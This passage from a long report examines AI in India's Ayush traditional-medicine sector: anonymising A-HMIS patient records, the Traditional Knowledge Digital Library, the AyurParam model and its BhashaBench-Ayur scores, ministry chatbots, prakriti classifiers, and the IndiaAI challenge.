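| 46 | A | Sciatica | None |
| 48 | B | Parkinson's disease | Alcohol dependence |
| 62 | C | Gout | Diabetes |
| 65 | C | Rheumatoid arthritis | None |
| 67 | D | Osteoarthritis of the knee | Diabetes |

Motor neurone disease is rare, and a village of a few thousand people is unlikely to have two cases. A neighbour who knows that a 43-year-old in village A has the disease can match that person to the first row and learn about their depression.

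One common safeguard is k-anonymity, which Sweeney helped to develop. The publisher first decides which columns an outsider might already know, in this case age, village and diagnosis. A table is k-anonymous if every combination of values in those columns appears in at least k rows. In the table above, every combination appears once, so k is 1. Broader categories raise it to 3:

| Age | Area | Diagnosis | Also recorded |
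|---|---|---|---|
| 40–49 | North | Disorder of the nervous system | Depression |
| 40–49 | North | Disorder of the nervous system | None |
| 40–49 | North | Disorder of the nervous system | Alcohol dependence |
| 60–69 | South | Disorder of the joints | Diabetes |
| 60–69 | South | Disorder of the joints | None |
| 60–69 | South | Disorder of the joints | Diabetes |

The neighbour now has three possible rows and can't tell which is the right one. But a researcher can no longer study motor neurone disease, because its one case is mixed in with sciatica, which has a different cause and a much better outlook. It would also be impossible to notice a cluster of illness around one village's well. The publisher could instead delete the first row and keep the other diagnoses, but then the rare disease disappears from the data.

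The protection is also incomplete. Someone who knows that a 62-year-old with gout is in the table can work out that this person has a two in three chance of having diabetes, even without knowing which row is theirs. Real records are harder to protect than this example because a patient with ten visits has ten dates, and very few people share all ten.

Some features of Ayush records could make patients easier to identify. Pairing traditional diagnosis codes with conventional ones is useful for research but makes each combination rarer. Some groups are also very small. The NAMASTE reply lists only two homoeopathic inpatient entries for Rajasthan, and 40 Siddha inpatient entries across all the states, all from Kerala. In a dataset with columns for system, state and type of care, the two Rajasthan entries would be nearly identifiable even without ages.

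Developers could instead use records without receiving a copy. On 31 October 2026 MeitY launched a handbook on the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA) for AI training, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt rolls out data-sharing framework to boost AI training while protecting privacy* (2026). DEPA is meant to let developers train a model inside a secure computing environment and take away the model but not the records. In July the electronics minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, proposed testing "data trusts" at the Indian Institute of Technology in Hyderabad. These would hold datasets for particular sectors under fixed usage policies, as Prokerala's *Govt considers pilot AI data trust at IIT Hyderabad* (2026) reported. Either arrangement would suit A-HMIS records better than an open download.

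### Who should profit from traditional knowledge

Plant data and old texts raise no privacy problem, but people in India have long argued about whether to share them freely. The argument goes back to 1995, when the United States granted two researchers in Mississippi a patent for using turmeric to heal wounds, a household remedy in India. India's Council of Scientific and Industrial Research (CSIR) challenged the patent with older publications, including a Sanskrit text, and the patent office revoked it in 1997. A similar dispute in Europe, over a fungicide made from the neem tree, ended in 2005.

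An invention has to be new to be patented. The turmeric claim was approved because the examiner had no practical way to search Indian medical literature. So in 2001 CSIR and the department that later became the Ministry of Ayush started the Traditional Knowledge Digital Library. Its staff record each formulation from classical texts of Ayurveda, Unani, Siddha and yoga in a standard form and make it available in English, French, German, Spanish and Japanese. The library has more than 400,000 entries.

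A patent examiner reviewing an application for a herbal diabetes mixture, for example, can search the library by plant and disease. If an old text describes the same mixture for the same purpose, the examiner cites it, and the applicant has to narrow the claim or give up. This usually happens before the patent office grants a patent, and it costs far less than a lawsuit afterwards. The government credits the library with getting more than 300 applications refused, withdrawn or amended.

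The library is not open to the public. More than a dozen patent offices, including the American, European and Japanese ones, can search it under agreements that allow them to share its contents only as citations. In August 2022 the cabinet approved opening it in stages to paying subscribers, such as companies and researchers.

The case for keeping the library closed is mainly commercial. A drug company could use the entries as a list of promising leads, isolate a compound from one of the plants, and patent that compound or a new way of making it. The library cannot prevent this, because the compound may be new. Once the company has a copy, India has lost most of its bargaining power. If the company trained a model on the text, it would be very hard to prove where an idea came from.

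Supporters of openness can reply that most of these texts have been in print for generations. A large foreign company can buy the books and pay someone to read Sanskrit, while a small Indian start-up or a college often cannot. Secrecy also makes it harder for outside scientists to check the claims. In patent law, a dated public dataset counts as earlier knowledge just as a private library does, if examiners can find it, so open publication would keep much of the protection against patents like the turmeric one.

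Under India's Biological Diversity Act of 2002, foreign companies need approval to use Indian biological resources or the knowledge associated with them, and may have to share the benefits. A 2023 amendment relaxed the duties for Indian users of codified knowledge, which is knowledge recorded in the recognised texts. This makes some sense, because nobody can say which community should be paid for a recipe in a two-thousand-year-old treatise.

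The case for openness is stronger for the classical texts, and the ministry has already moved in that direction with DRAVYA. A folk remedy known to one forest community, by contrast, may never have appeared in print, and living people could reasonably expect a share of the profits. CCRAS's plant surveys since 1969 have partly looked at how local people use plants, so their records may well include such remedies. AIKosh's restricted setting would let the council see who wants the data and refuse a request, but the platform accepts no responsibility if a user breaks the licence.

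## Language models that answer questions about Ayurveda

Developers have already trained language models on Ayurvedic texts. The best documented is probably AyurParam, a small model that took only a few hundred GPU-hours to train. BharatGen, a consortium led by the Indian Institute of Technology in Bombay, had put it online by September 2025 and published a paper about it that November. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) lists BharatGen among the twelve groups whose general models IndiaAI supports.

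### How BharatGen made AyurParam

In *AyurParam*, Gorugantu, Nauman and colleagues (2025) took their list of subjects from India's Ayurveda degrees and the classical treatises. They set a quota for each subject so that the collection would not fill up with whatever was easiest to find, such as manuals of panchakarma (purges, enemas and other cleansing treatments).

The team gathered about 1,000 books and documents in Sanskrit, Hindi, Marathi and English, totalling roughly 150,000 pages and 54.5 million words. About 600 came from public digital archives and the rest from institutional or government repositories. The team used only works with a clear open licence for training and does not report how many qualified.

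Many of the books existed only as scans, so the AyurParam team used Surya, a text-recognition program, to convert them to text. *BHASHABENCH V1* (Devane, Nauman and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which Surya's output was 98.9% similar to the original Hindi text, or roughly one wrong character in ninety. Surya would probably make more errors on old Sanskrit books in worn type. The team removed or cleaned pages on which the program reported low confidence, but some errors must remain, and a single wrong letter can change the name of a plant.

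The team used Qwen3-235B, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to write most of the questions and answers for training. Qwen3-235B is about 80 times the size of AyurParam. It received one passage at a time, and its answers had to follow from that passage without outside knowledge or advice on treatment.

| Kind of training example | Number |
|---|---|
| Plain questions and answers | 1.27 million |
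| Objective questions, such as multiple choice | 0.9 million |
| Reasoning over several turns of conversation | 1.51 million |
| Questions about a supplied passage | 1.07 million |
| Total | 4.75 million |

That is about 32 examples per page, or one for every 11 or 12 words of the source. Many examples must therefore repeat the same fact in another form or language, so the total is a poor measure of how much Ayurveda the training data covers.

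Ayurveda practitioners checked the examples drawn from 50 to 300 pages of each of ten books, at most 3,000 pages or 2% of the collection. They found answers that generalised too far or relied on reasoning the passage did not support, so the team changed its instructions to Qwen3. Software then compared the wording of each answer with its passage. A language model judged the doubtful cases, and practitioners reviewed a sample of those, along with examples from poorly scanned pages and from high-risk subjects such as surgery.

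Gorugantu and colleagues report that the practitioners' review greatly reduced invented answers, but they give no error rate from before or after. The rate can be high in this kind of work. In *IKS-Instruct*, Singaravelu, Muruganantham and colleagues (2026) had a language model write worked examples of Vedic mathematics, a set of Indian methods for mental arithmetic, and 67% were wrong before filtering. Most mistakes were in the arithmetic or the order of the steps. Answers taken from a passage should be wrong much less often, so AyurParam's examples were probably far more accurate.

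The last stage was fine-tuning, which means giving a finished model further training on narrower material. The team started from BharatGen's own Param-1-2.9B-Instruct, a model with 2.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). It had already learned English and Hindi from 7.5 trillion tokens, or fragments of words, according to BharatGen (2026). During fine-tuning the model went through all the examples three times, and the computer adjusted the parameters after each batch of 1,024, for a total of about

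3 × 4,750,000 ÷ 1,024 ≈ 13,900 adjustments.

### The test

BharatGen also built the main test of such models, BhashaBench-Ayur. It is the Ayurveda part of a set that also covers farming, law and finance. Devane and colleagues collected public examination papers, extracted the text with Surya, and used a language model to separate the questions, options and answers. They removed duplicates and any questions with pictures or more than four options, then had experts check the rest.

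BharatGen's *BhashaBench-Ayur (BBA)* contains 14,963 questions, 9,348 in English and 5,615 in Hindi. It classes over half of them as easy and only 705 as hard. About 98% are ordinary multiple-choice questions.

The test's largest subjects are general medicine, with 3,134 questions, and pharmacology and therapeutics, with 2,972. It also includes 210 questions on research methods and statistics, because Ayurveda students sit papers in conventional subjects too. Qwen3-235B got 91.43% of those 210 questions right. BharatGen reports 49.43% for pharmacology and therapeutics, apparently for the same model. The model's overall score of 58.20% therefore combines very good results on material that any science student might know with much weaker results on Ayurvedic treatment.

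The right answer to many exam questions depends on the source, so a candidate has to know which one the examiner means. For example, the classical author Charaka counted 360 bones in the body and Sushruta counted 300, while modern anatomists count 206 in an adult.

### Scores with the guesses taken out

A candidate who knows nothing will still get about 25% on questions with four options. Suppose a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest blindly. Its score will be

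score = *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, which gives *k* = (score − 25%)/75%.

This is (39.97 − 25)/75, or about 20%, for AyurParam and (59.74 − 25)/75, or about 46%, for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

| Model | English | Hindi | All questions | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.75% | 54.73% | 59.74% | 46% |
| Qwen3-235B | 60.25% | 54.78% | 58.20% | 44% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 55.62% | 48.05% | 52.78% | 37% |
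| Gemma 2 27B, base version | 50.70% | 42.26% | 47.53% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 51.38% | 37.03% | 45.99% | 28% |
| Gemma 2 9B, base version | 48.16% | 37.92% | 44.32% | 26% |
| AyurParam | 41.12% | 38.04% | 39.97% | 20% |
| Gemma 2 27B, conversational version | 40.45% | 33.89% | 37.99% | 17% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, conversational version | 35.31% | 29.67% | 33.20% | 11% |

AyurParam scored about as well as a candidate who knows a fifth of the answers and guesses the rest. GPT-4o's score matched that of a candidate who knows more than twice as many. This correction for guessing is rough, because a model that can rule out two wrong options will beat blind guessing even if it can't identify the right one.

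AyurParam looks good for its size. It beat Llama 3.2 3B, which is about as large, by almost seven points. With nearly 15,000 questions, the margin of error from chance is under one point either way, too small to explain the difference. In Hindi, AyurParam scored slightly higher than DeepSeek-V3, a model more than 200 times larger.

Chance can strongly affect scores on the rarer kinds of question. Gorugantu and colleagues write that AyurParam is robust on prompts that need a lot of reasoning, but the test has only 27 assertion-and-reason questions, in which a candidate judges whether one statement explains another. AyurParam got 12 right, and a Llama model with about a third as many parameters got 16. With so few questions, neither score is good evidence of how well the model reasons.

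### How fair is the comparison?

Gorugantu and colleagues describe AyurParam as competitive with, or better than, much larger models. That is true of the models in their table, but the table stops at 27 billion parameters. GPT-4o, Qwen3-235B, gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-V3 are all missing. So are the base versions of Gemma 2, two of which beat AyurParam. (A base model has not yet had the further training that makes a conversational version follow instructions.)

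The team must have known these results, because the benchmark paper that includes them all is dated five days earlier and eight of AyurParam's ten authors also worked on it. To its credit, BharatGen published the unfavourable numbers, and it describes AyurParam on its page for the test as "competitive but not superior" to large general models. But the same group made the model, wrote the test and did the marking, and there appears to be no independent replication.

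Devane and colleagues marked the models in different ways. For open models, they used a program that calculates how likely the model is to continue the question with each of the four options and counts the most likely one as its answer, so the model doesn't write anything. GPT-4o, which outsiders can use only through OpenAI's servers, had to write out its answer.

The first method may be unfair to conversational models, which are designed to receive questions in a particular layout and might begin a reply with "The correct option is". Gemma 2 27B scored 47.53% in its base version and 37.99% in its conversational one, and it seems unlikely that conversational training removed that much knowledge of Ayurveda. If the method lowered Gemma's score by almost ten points, AyurParam's two-point lead over the conversational version means little. The same problem could have lowered AyurParam's own score,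 so its 20-point gap to GPT-4o is also uncertain, although a gap that size is probably mostly real.

Gorugantu and colleagues do not compare AyurParam with the same model before fine-tuning, which would be the most useful comparison. The benchmark paper has a row called "Param-1", the name of the underlying model, but its English, Hindi and overall scores match AyurParam's to the second decimal, so the row is most likely AyurParam under a shorter name. Without a separate score for the original model, readers cannot tell how much the 4.75 million examples helped.

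Some of the test questions may also have been in AyurParam's training data, which included about 0.9 million objective questions. The examination papers used in the test had long been public. Qwen3 generated the training questions from books, but a book for examination candidates may well reprint old papers. Gorugantu and colleagues describe removing duplicate pages from their collection, but not comparing the training questions with the test.

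Such a check is fairly simple. A program looks for long runs of words that appear in both a training question and a test question, and the developers then score the model again without the matching questions. Some overlap in content is legitimate, because examiners and Qwen3 both used the same treatises. AyurParam's low score also makes large-scale memorisation unlikely. GPT-4o's training data may have included the same papers from the web, so overlap could have helped either model.

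### Models released since 2025

All these scores date from 2025, and developers have since replaced most of the models. No 2026 scores on BhashaBench-Ayur appear to be public, but current models would probably do better than GPT-4o. Agarwal and Jain report that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94.1% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. GPT-4o answered a little over half of them correctly in 2024. Progress in physics and chemistry may not carry over fully to Ayurveda, which makes up far less of general models' training text, but there is no reason to assume that current models fail.

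BharatGen has not repeated the test for its newer, larger model, described in *Param2 17B A2.4B Thinking*. The results listed there cover several Indian languages and Indian culture but not Ayurveda. Agarwal and Jain describe BharatGen's public results as limited and warn against treating a missing score as a missing ability. Other developers could add results, since BharatGen's *BHASHABENCH V1*, the test's ranking page, invites them to email their results.

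By August 2026, AIKosh also listed *BhashaBench-Multi*, a version of the test that covers the same four fields in English and 22 Indian languages. The listing has a "translation" tag, so the questions are probably translations of the originals, and a poor translation could lower a model's score. The listing includes no scores.

The nearest result from 2026 is for Tibetan medicine, which India regulates as Sowa-Rigpa. *TreeProbe* (2026) reports that the best model without worked examples, Qwen3.5-397B, averaged 60.55% on multiple-choice questions, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 40.61%. When the models wrote longer answers in Tibetan, they scored between 0.83 and 0.89 for language quality, apparently out of 1, but mostly between 0.2 and 0.5 for accuracy, completeness and faithfulness to Tibetan medical ideas. A well-written answer can therefore still be poor on the medicine. Models have much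 less Tibetan than Hindi or English in their training data, so these scores can't be used to predict how well they would answer questions about Ayurveda.

### Knowing the texts and knowing what works

Even a perfect score on BhashaBench-Ayur would not show whether Ayurvedic treatments work. For example, the sample question in BharatGen's *AyurParam*, the guide that accompanies the model, asks for the pathogenesis of amavata "according to Ayurveda".

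Amavata is a disease of painful, swollen joints that physicians usually match with rheumatoid arthritis. The textbook explanation is roughly that weak digestion leaves a half-digested residue called ama, which vata carries around the body until it settles in the joints. A well-known Sanskrit verse recommends castor oil, calling it the lion that kills the elephant of amavata. A model that picks castor oil would be marked correct on an exam question about which oil the texts prescribe for amavata.

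Researchers could test whether castor oil helps by giving it to some patients and a placebo to others, then comparing their joints some months later. The correct examination answer would be castor oil whatever they found, because the question is about what Sanskrit literature says. A model can answer it from the texts, as could a historian who has never treated anyone.

AyurParam's training answers were also checked against texts, not patient outcomes. Qwen3's answers had to agree with the passage, the software measured how closely they did, and the practitioners looked for claims that the passage did not support. More books and a larger model would make the answers more faithful to the texts, which is valuable to a student or a physician looking for a reference, but the model would also repeat any errors about remedies more reliably.

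The sample question is safe because it includes the words "according to Ayurveda". A patient with swollen fingers will leave those words out and ask what to take. Rheumatoid arthritis can permanently damage joints if it is treated late, so an answer that would earn full marks in an exam could still harm the patient if it kept them from seeing a rheumatologist.

Gorugantu and colleagues intend AyurParam for education and research. They write that it has no explicit safety mechanism against harmful advice, that it does not account for a patient's history or reasons to avoid a medicine, and that nobody has clinically validated its answers. Ayurveda experts did not evaluate the finished model.

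BharatGen (2025) is less careful in the model's AIKosh listing, which includes "clinical guidance" among the things AyurParam can handle. The model's licence lets anyone use it for almost any purpose if they give credit. The listing had only 20 downloads by November 2026, but developers can also get the model elsewhere. On the Hugging Face page for BharatGen's *AyurParam*, an engineering student described building it into an app that would give Indian users a mix of biomedical and Ayurvedic guidance.

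### The ministry's chatbots

The Ministry of Ayush described six chatbots of its own in a statement of 19 September 2026, which IANS reported. No one appears to have published an evaluation of any of them. The last column of the table below lists what an evaluation might check.

| Chatbot | Intended users | Purpose | A possible check |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAISP Chatbot | Citizens | General information about Ayush | Does it send someone with chest pain to a hospital? |
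| ARP Research Assistant | Researchers | Finding studies on the Ayush Research Portal | Do the papers it cites exist, and did they find what it reports? |
| eLMS Chatbot | Students and colleges | Student administration | Do its dates and rules match the college's? |
| e-CHARAK Chatbot | Traders | The medicinal-plant trade | Can it tell apart plants sold under one name? |
| Yoga Saarthi | People who want to do yoga | Recommending yoga | Does it warn someone with glaucoma against headstands? |
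| Nivesh Saarthi | Investors | Investment in the Ayush sector | Are the rules it describes still in force? |

The risks vary widely. A wrong date from the student chatbot is a minor problem that a phone call can fix. The yoga chatbot could injure someone with glaucoma by recommending upside-down poses, which raise the pressure inside the eye, already a danger in that disease. In the plant trade, names often cause the difficulty. Dealers use "brahmi" for two unrelated herbs, *Bacopa monnieri* and *Centella asiatica*, and a chatbot that treats them as one could lead a manufacturer to buy the wrong plant.

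The citizens' chatbot needs the most careful testing because its users are the least able to notice an error and the most likely to take a statement about what Ayurveda teaches as advice. The ministry could have both Ayurvedic physicians and conventional doctors mark the chatbot's answers to a few hundred realistic questions, and publish the results. It would need to do this in several languages. GPT-4o scored eight points lower in Hindi than in English on BhashaBench-Ayur, although part of that gap may be because the questions differed between the two languages.

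The ministry's statement does not name the models behind the chatbots, and there is no sign that any of the chatbots uses AyurParam. The models' examination scores might not be very informative anyway, because BhashaBench-Ayur tested models on answering from memory, whereas many chatbots first search a collection of documents and base their answers on what they find. A research assistant that works this way can do well with a model that remembers little Ayurveda, as long as the search finds the right papers. It can also summarise a bad study accurately. Being listed on the Ayush Research Portal does not guarantee a study's quality, so a useful assistant would have to tell the researcher how many patients a trial had and whether it had a comparison group, as well as the trial's conclusions.

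## Predicting constitution and choosing treatments from patient data

AyurParam and the ministry's chatbots work from texts. Researchers have also trained much smaller models on data about people, often to predict prakriti, the constitution that Ayurvedic physicians judge from a person's body and habits. In January 2026 IndiaAI and the Ministry of Ayush asked developers for a more ambitious system that would use hospital records to spot outbreaks and recommend treatments.

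### How a model learns to classify prakriti

Developers train a prakriti classifier on a table with one row per person. Most columns hold questionnaire answers and measurements such as height and weight, and the last holds the type that a practitioner assigned. The model learns to predict that type from the other columns, and developers test it by counting how often it matches the practitioner's judgement of new people.

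The model has to account for combinations of traits. In *Recapitulation of Ayurveda constitution types by machine learning of phenotypic traits*, Tiwari, Kutum and colleagues (2017) give the example of thin skin, which may indicate either vata or pitta. The physician reads thin skin as vata if it is also dry and rough, and as pitta if it is oily and soft.

The practitioner's label is the only "right answer" available, so the model can only learn to imitate practitioners. AI for brain scans also starts from experts' judgments. PIB's *Trust, Diversity and Inclusion* (2026) describes Scaida BrainCT, a program based on about 2,000 scans that radiologists had checked. An operation or a later scan can show that a radiologist was wrong about a bleed, but no comparable test can show that a person labelled kapha is really pitta.

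### The 2017 study near Pune

Tiwari and colleagues worked in 22 villages near Pune, in western India. Field assistants screened 10,100 healthy adults aged 18 to 40, looking for people with one clearly dominant dosha, and physicians examined 528 of them in detail. The main analysis used the 147 people with these "extreme" types: 66 vata, 46 kapha and 35 pitta.

The team first used a program to group the 147 people by their answers to 133 questions, without giving it the physicians' labels. It found three groups, which matched the labels for 93.9% of people. When the team repeated this with only the women, the program found four groups, two of which were close together and corresponded to kapha.

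The team then trained models on the labels with three methods. One of them, LASSO, gives each question a weight and chooses the weights that minimise

prediction error + λ × (sum of the sizes of the weights).

The second term is a penalty for using many questions. As λ rises, the weights of the less useful questions fall to zero, removing those questions from the model. LASSO kept 39 of the 133 questions. Elastic net, a variant that tends to keep groups of related questions together, kept 61. A random forest, which takes a vote among thousands of simple decision trees, used 59.

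All three models correctly classified the 16 people the team had held back for testing. The test was so small that a model with a true accuracy of 83% would get all 16 right about one time in twenty.

A better test used 96 people from North India, also of extreme types. The team retrained the models on the 106 questions that the two datasets had in common. Converted from percentages into people, the numbers classified correctly were:

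| Method | Kapha (29 people) | Pitta (29 people) | Vata (38 people) | All 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LASSO | 27 | 24 | 36 | 87 (91%) |
| Elastic net | 28 | 25 | 37 | 90 (94%) |
| Random forest | 29 | 23 | 37 | 89 (93%) |

These are good results from so little training data, and they suggest that a much shorter questionnaire would be enough for people of extreme types. But the second population was not fully independent, because the questionnaire came from the researchers' earlier study of that same North Indian group. In Pune, one group of physicians assigned types from the recorded answers, so the models were partly reconstructing the physicians' decisions from the same information the physicians had used.

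Tiwari and colleagues also conclude that prakriti types are "distinct verifiable clusters". The selection of participants weakens this claim, because choosing people who are clearly vata, pitta or kapha could produce three groups even if prakriti varies continuously in the population. Similarly, a program given data on only very short and very tall people would find two neat groups, although height varies continuously.

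### Most people have a mixed type

Extreme types make up nearly 10% of the population, according to Tiwari and colleagues. The other 90% or so have two or three prominent doshas and are harder to classify. If a woman gives answers typical of vata to 90 of 133 questions, a few misunderstandings won't change her result. But if she gives 50 vata answers and 47 pitta ones, changing two answers from vata to pitta would put pitta ahead.

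The team tried to separate extreme from mixed types, using the 147 people and another 106 with two dominant doshas. They ran everyone's data through the first set of models and looked at the highest probability each person received. A 95% probability of vata suggests an extreme type, while 50% suggests a mixture. The best versions correctly classified 88–100% of the extreme types and 90–100% of the mixed ones.

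Those figures are probably optimistic, because the team picked the best of ten versions for each method and each test group had only about 25 people. More than half of the sample also had an extreme type, a much larger share than in the population. The random forest correctly classified 93% of people with extreme types and 90% of those with mixed types. At those rates, among 1,000 ordinary people, it would correctly label 93 of the 100 with an extreme type, but it would also label 90 of the 900 with a mixed type as extreme. About half of the people it labelled extreme would therefore have a mixed type.

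Even if this second step worked perfectly, it would only identify a person as mixed, not which doshas are involved. The sample had nobody with all three doshas in balance. Tiwari and colleagues acknowledge that extreme and mixed types overlapped and that this reduced accuracy.

### How far practitioners agree

If two practitioners often give the same person different types, a model trained on one of them can't agree well with the other. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement that would happen by chance:

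κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two practitioners each call 80 of 100 people mixed and 20 extreme. If they chose at random in those proportions, both would say "mixed" for about 64 people and "extreme" for about 4, so they would agree on 68%. If they agree on 76%, kappa is only (0.76 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.25, because chance alone would produce most of that agreement.

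A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. One common scale labels values up to 0.20 "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate" and up to 0.80 "substantial".

In *Interrater Reliability of Diagnostic Methods in Traditional Indian Ayurvedic Medicine*, Kurande, Bilgrau and colleagues (2013) had 15 registered Ayurvedic doctors independently examine 20 healthy students aged 18 to 20. They measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which counts near matches, such as vata and vata-pitta, as partial agreement. The average kappa over all 105 pairs of doctors was 0.28 for prakriti (constitution), 0.17 for tongue examination and 0.07 for pulse examination.

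Only 12 of the 105 pairs of doctors agreed on prakriti significantly more than chance would predict. The test was strict and involved just 20 students, so the other 93 pairs weren't necessarily guessing. Average agreement was clearly above chance. Kurande and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have looked at different numbers of traits, skipped questions or worded them differently.

A questionnaire and a computer program each agreed moderately with the constitution type that most of the 15 doctors chose. Pooling opinions seems to remove some noise, so developers could get better training labels from panels of doctors, but at much greater cost.

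Kessler, Morandi and colleagues (2019), in *Reliability of Ayurvedic Diagnosis for Knee Osteoarthritis Patients*, found almost no agreement between experts on patients' constitution (prakriti). At a Berlin hospital, four experts took turns examining 30 patients for up to 40 minutes each, using the same form. The overall kappa for prakriti was 0.02, and no pair of experts scored above 0.13. Differences in training do not seem to explain this, since the three experts who had trained mainly in conventional medicine in Europe did not agree among themselves either.

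The Berlin team's 95% consensus on the main diagnosis is less impressive than it looks, because all the experts knew in advance that every patient had osteoarthritis of the knee, and they settled the final diagnosis in discussion.

Kessler and colleagues point out that symptoms of a disease can obscure a patient's constitution. This matters for A-HMIS, the ministry's hospital records system, because most hospital patients are ill. Its prakriti labels may be closer in quality to the Berlin ones than to those that specially trained physicians gave healthy villagers. The millions of assessments from the national prakriti campaign have a different weakness. Where the type is a questionnaire score, a model will learn the scoring formula, which the developers could have copied directly.

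Prakriti could still have a biological basis despite the low agreement. Kurande and colleagues cite an association between prakriti and variants of CYP2C19, a gene for a liver enzyme that breaks down several medicines. If results like this held up in large samples, the labels would contain some information about the body. A doctor could still learn more directly from a genetic test how a patient will process one of those medicines.

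### Research up to 2026

Researchers have since added photographs, pulse sensors and other devices to the questionnaires. In *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Technologies in Prakriti Assessment*, Allam, Kothainayagi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 studies from searches up to January 2026. They report that most available datasets are small or come from one institution, that outside validation is rare, and that training labels still depend on physicians' subjective judgements. The Pune team's test on a second population, though flawed, is therefore more than most of the field has done.

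The best-supported tool in the review is AyuSoft, which scores a questionnaire using rules based on the classical texts. In published studies, its agreement with clinicians reached 80%, with a kappa of about 0.7. It did better on vata than on kapha. The comparison is worth repeating with new doctors and patients, because 80% is an upper limit and the kappa is much higher than Kurande and colleagues found between individual doctors.

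Prakriti is supposed to last for life, but a watch that records sleep and heart rate for a week will also pick up the effects of a fever, a hot spell or a stressful exam. Ayurvedic physicians call a temporary imbalance vikriti, and Allam and colleagues found no long-term studies showing that AI can distinguish it from prakriti. Researchers could start by measuring the same people twice, six months apart, and counting how many change type.

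Allam and colleagues conclude that AI can make prakriti assessment more accurate and reproducible. Better reproducibility is plausible, since a program produces the same output whenever it receives the same inputs. Their review gives little support for the claim about accuracy, because there is no agreed standard to measure it against.

### The Ayush task in the IndiaAI challenge

IndiaAI launched its Innovation Challenge on 15 January 2026 with three tasks, two of them for the ministry for small businesses. The Ayush task was to build one system on top of A-HMIS that would take dictated patient records, detect outbreaks and recommend treatments.

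Companies, start-ups, universities and individual researchers could enter, but IndiaAI wanted "market deployed" products that needed only refinement. Up to three teams for each task could receive Rs 25 lakh to run a pilot. The winner of each task could then get a two-year contract worth up to Rs 1 crore. IndiaAI advertised a prize pool of Rs 5.25 crore, but that covers all three tasks. The Ayush share is at most

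3 × Rs 25 lakh + Rs 1 crore = Rs 1.75 crore.

The contract money has to cover installing, running and maintaining the system. If the winner served all 12,000 centres that IndiaAI attributes to A-HMIS, Rs 1 crore over two years would be about Rs 417 per centre per year. That looks low for software that handles speech in many languages, although the winner may also sell the product outside government.

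IndiaAI moved the deadline from 22 February to 2 March, and its timetable gives no dates for the later stages. AIKosh's page for the challenge listed no shortlisted teams in late July. On 19 September, according to IANS, the ministry was still describing what the Ayush task aimed to achieve. No results appear to have been published by early December, so it is unclear whether any team has built the whole system.

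IndiaAI's technical criteria are mostly standard measures for classifiers, including accuracy, precision (the share of positive predictions that are right) and recall (the share of real positives that the model finds). These measures require a known right answer, which is much easier to obtain for some of the system's three parts than for others.

### Dictated records

A practitioner might dictate a note in Marathi that includes Sanskrit disease names and English drug names. The software would convert the speech to text, translate it where necessary and put each fact in the correct field of the patient's record. This could save time in the clinic, and better records would help with the ministry's other plans.

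It is also the easiest part to validate. Researchers could record a few hundred consultations in each language, with the patients' consent, and have people who speak the language write out the correct records. Then they could count the mistakes. The usual measure is

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) / words in the correct text.

A note with a low error rate can still contain a serious error. If the software drops the word "no" from "no history of diabetes" in a 100-word note, the error rate is only 1%, but the record lists the patient as diabetic. A useful evaluation would therefore count errors in diagnoses, medicines and doses separately. Practitioners can catch many of these errors by reading the note before they save it.

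### Outbreak alerts

Outbreak software begins with an estimate of how many cases a clinic should expect. Suppose a clinic normally sees 10 patients with diarrhoea a week. If cases arrive independently, the weekly count will typically vary by about √10, or 3.2, either way. In a week with 22 cases, the anomaly score is

(22 − 10)/√10 ≈ 3.8,

which would very rarely happen by chance.

Spatial models combine evidence from neighbouring places. If three nearby clinics each have 15 cases when 10 are expected, each has a score of 1.6, which is unremarkable. Together they have 45 cases when 30 are expected, and the score rises to 2.7. IndiaAI also suggests forecasting with graph neural networks, which represent clinics as linked points and learn from past data how a rise in one place tends to precede a rise in another.

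The number of centres makes false alarms a problem. If the software sounds an alarm whenever a centre's count is so high that chance would produce it only once in 1,000 weeks, 12,000 centres will produce about 12 false alarms a week for each disease. Monitoring ten diseases would produce about 120 a week, and health officers would soon stop reading them.

Changes in record-keeping can also look like an outbreak. A clinic that has just joined A-HMIS, or has entered a month of old paper records in one afternoon, will show a sudden jump in recorded cases. Patients with high fever or severe diarrhoea may go to a conventional hospital first, so an outbreak would appear late in Ayush records.

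Researchers could test the software by running it on past years' records and comparing its alerts with outbreaks that health authorities later confirmed. They would need to report how many outbreaks it found, how many days' warning it gave and how many false alarms it raised. Accuracy would be almost useless here, because if only 5 in every 1,000 weekly clinic counts belong to a real outbreak, software that never raises an alarm is 99.5% accurate. Its recall is zero, so the problem would show up under IndiaAI's other criteria.

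Validating this software is harder than checking dictation because outbreaks are rare and official records miss some of them. But laboratory tests can usually establish what happened, and the software can run for a year before anyone acts on its alerts.

### Treatment plans

The treatment part of the system would combine rules from Ayurveda, such as different diets for different prakriti types, with records of past patients. The software would group a new patient with similar people in A-HMIS, identify which treatments were followed by good outcomes, and suggest herbs, food, yoga or changes of habit.

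IndiaAI also wants to improve the recommendations through reinforcement learning. In this method, a program chooses an action, receives a score called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that scored high. Here the action would be a treatment plan, and the reward would be based on clinicians' feedback and the patient's later condition.

The prakriti rules would carry practitioners' disagreements about a patient's constitution into treatment. If one doctor labels a patient pitta and another labels the same patient vata-kapha, the software could recommend different plans, even if it applies its rules consistently.

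The conditions IndiaAI names are kidney and urinary stones, obesity and high blood pressure. Blood pressure is a convenient outcome because a nurse can measure it in a minute. Treatments for stones are harder to evaluate because many small stones pass without treatment. Patient records would therefore show many recoveries even after taking a herb that does nothing.

Classification scores could be misleading for treatment choice. In A-HMIS, the obvious correct answer for a treatment is what the doctor prescribed. A model that predicts prescriptions with 95% accuracy has learned the doctors' habits well, but it would score just as high if the treatments were useless.

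### Why past outcomes can mislead

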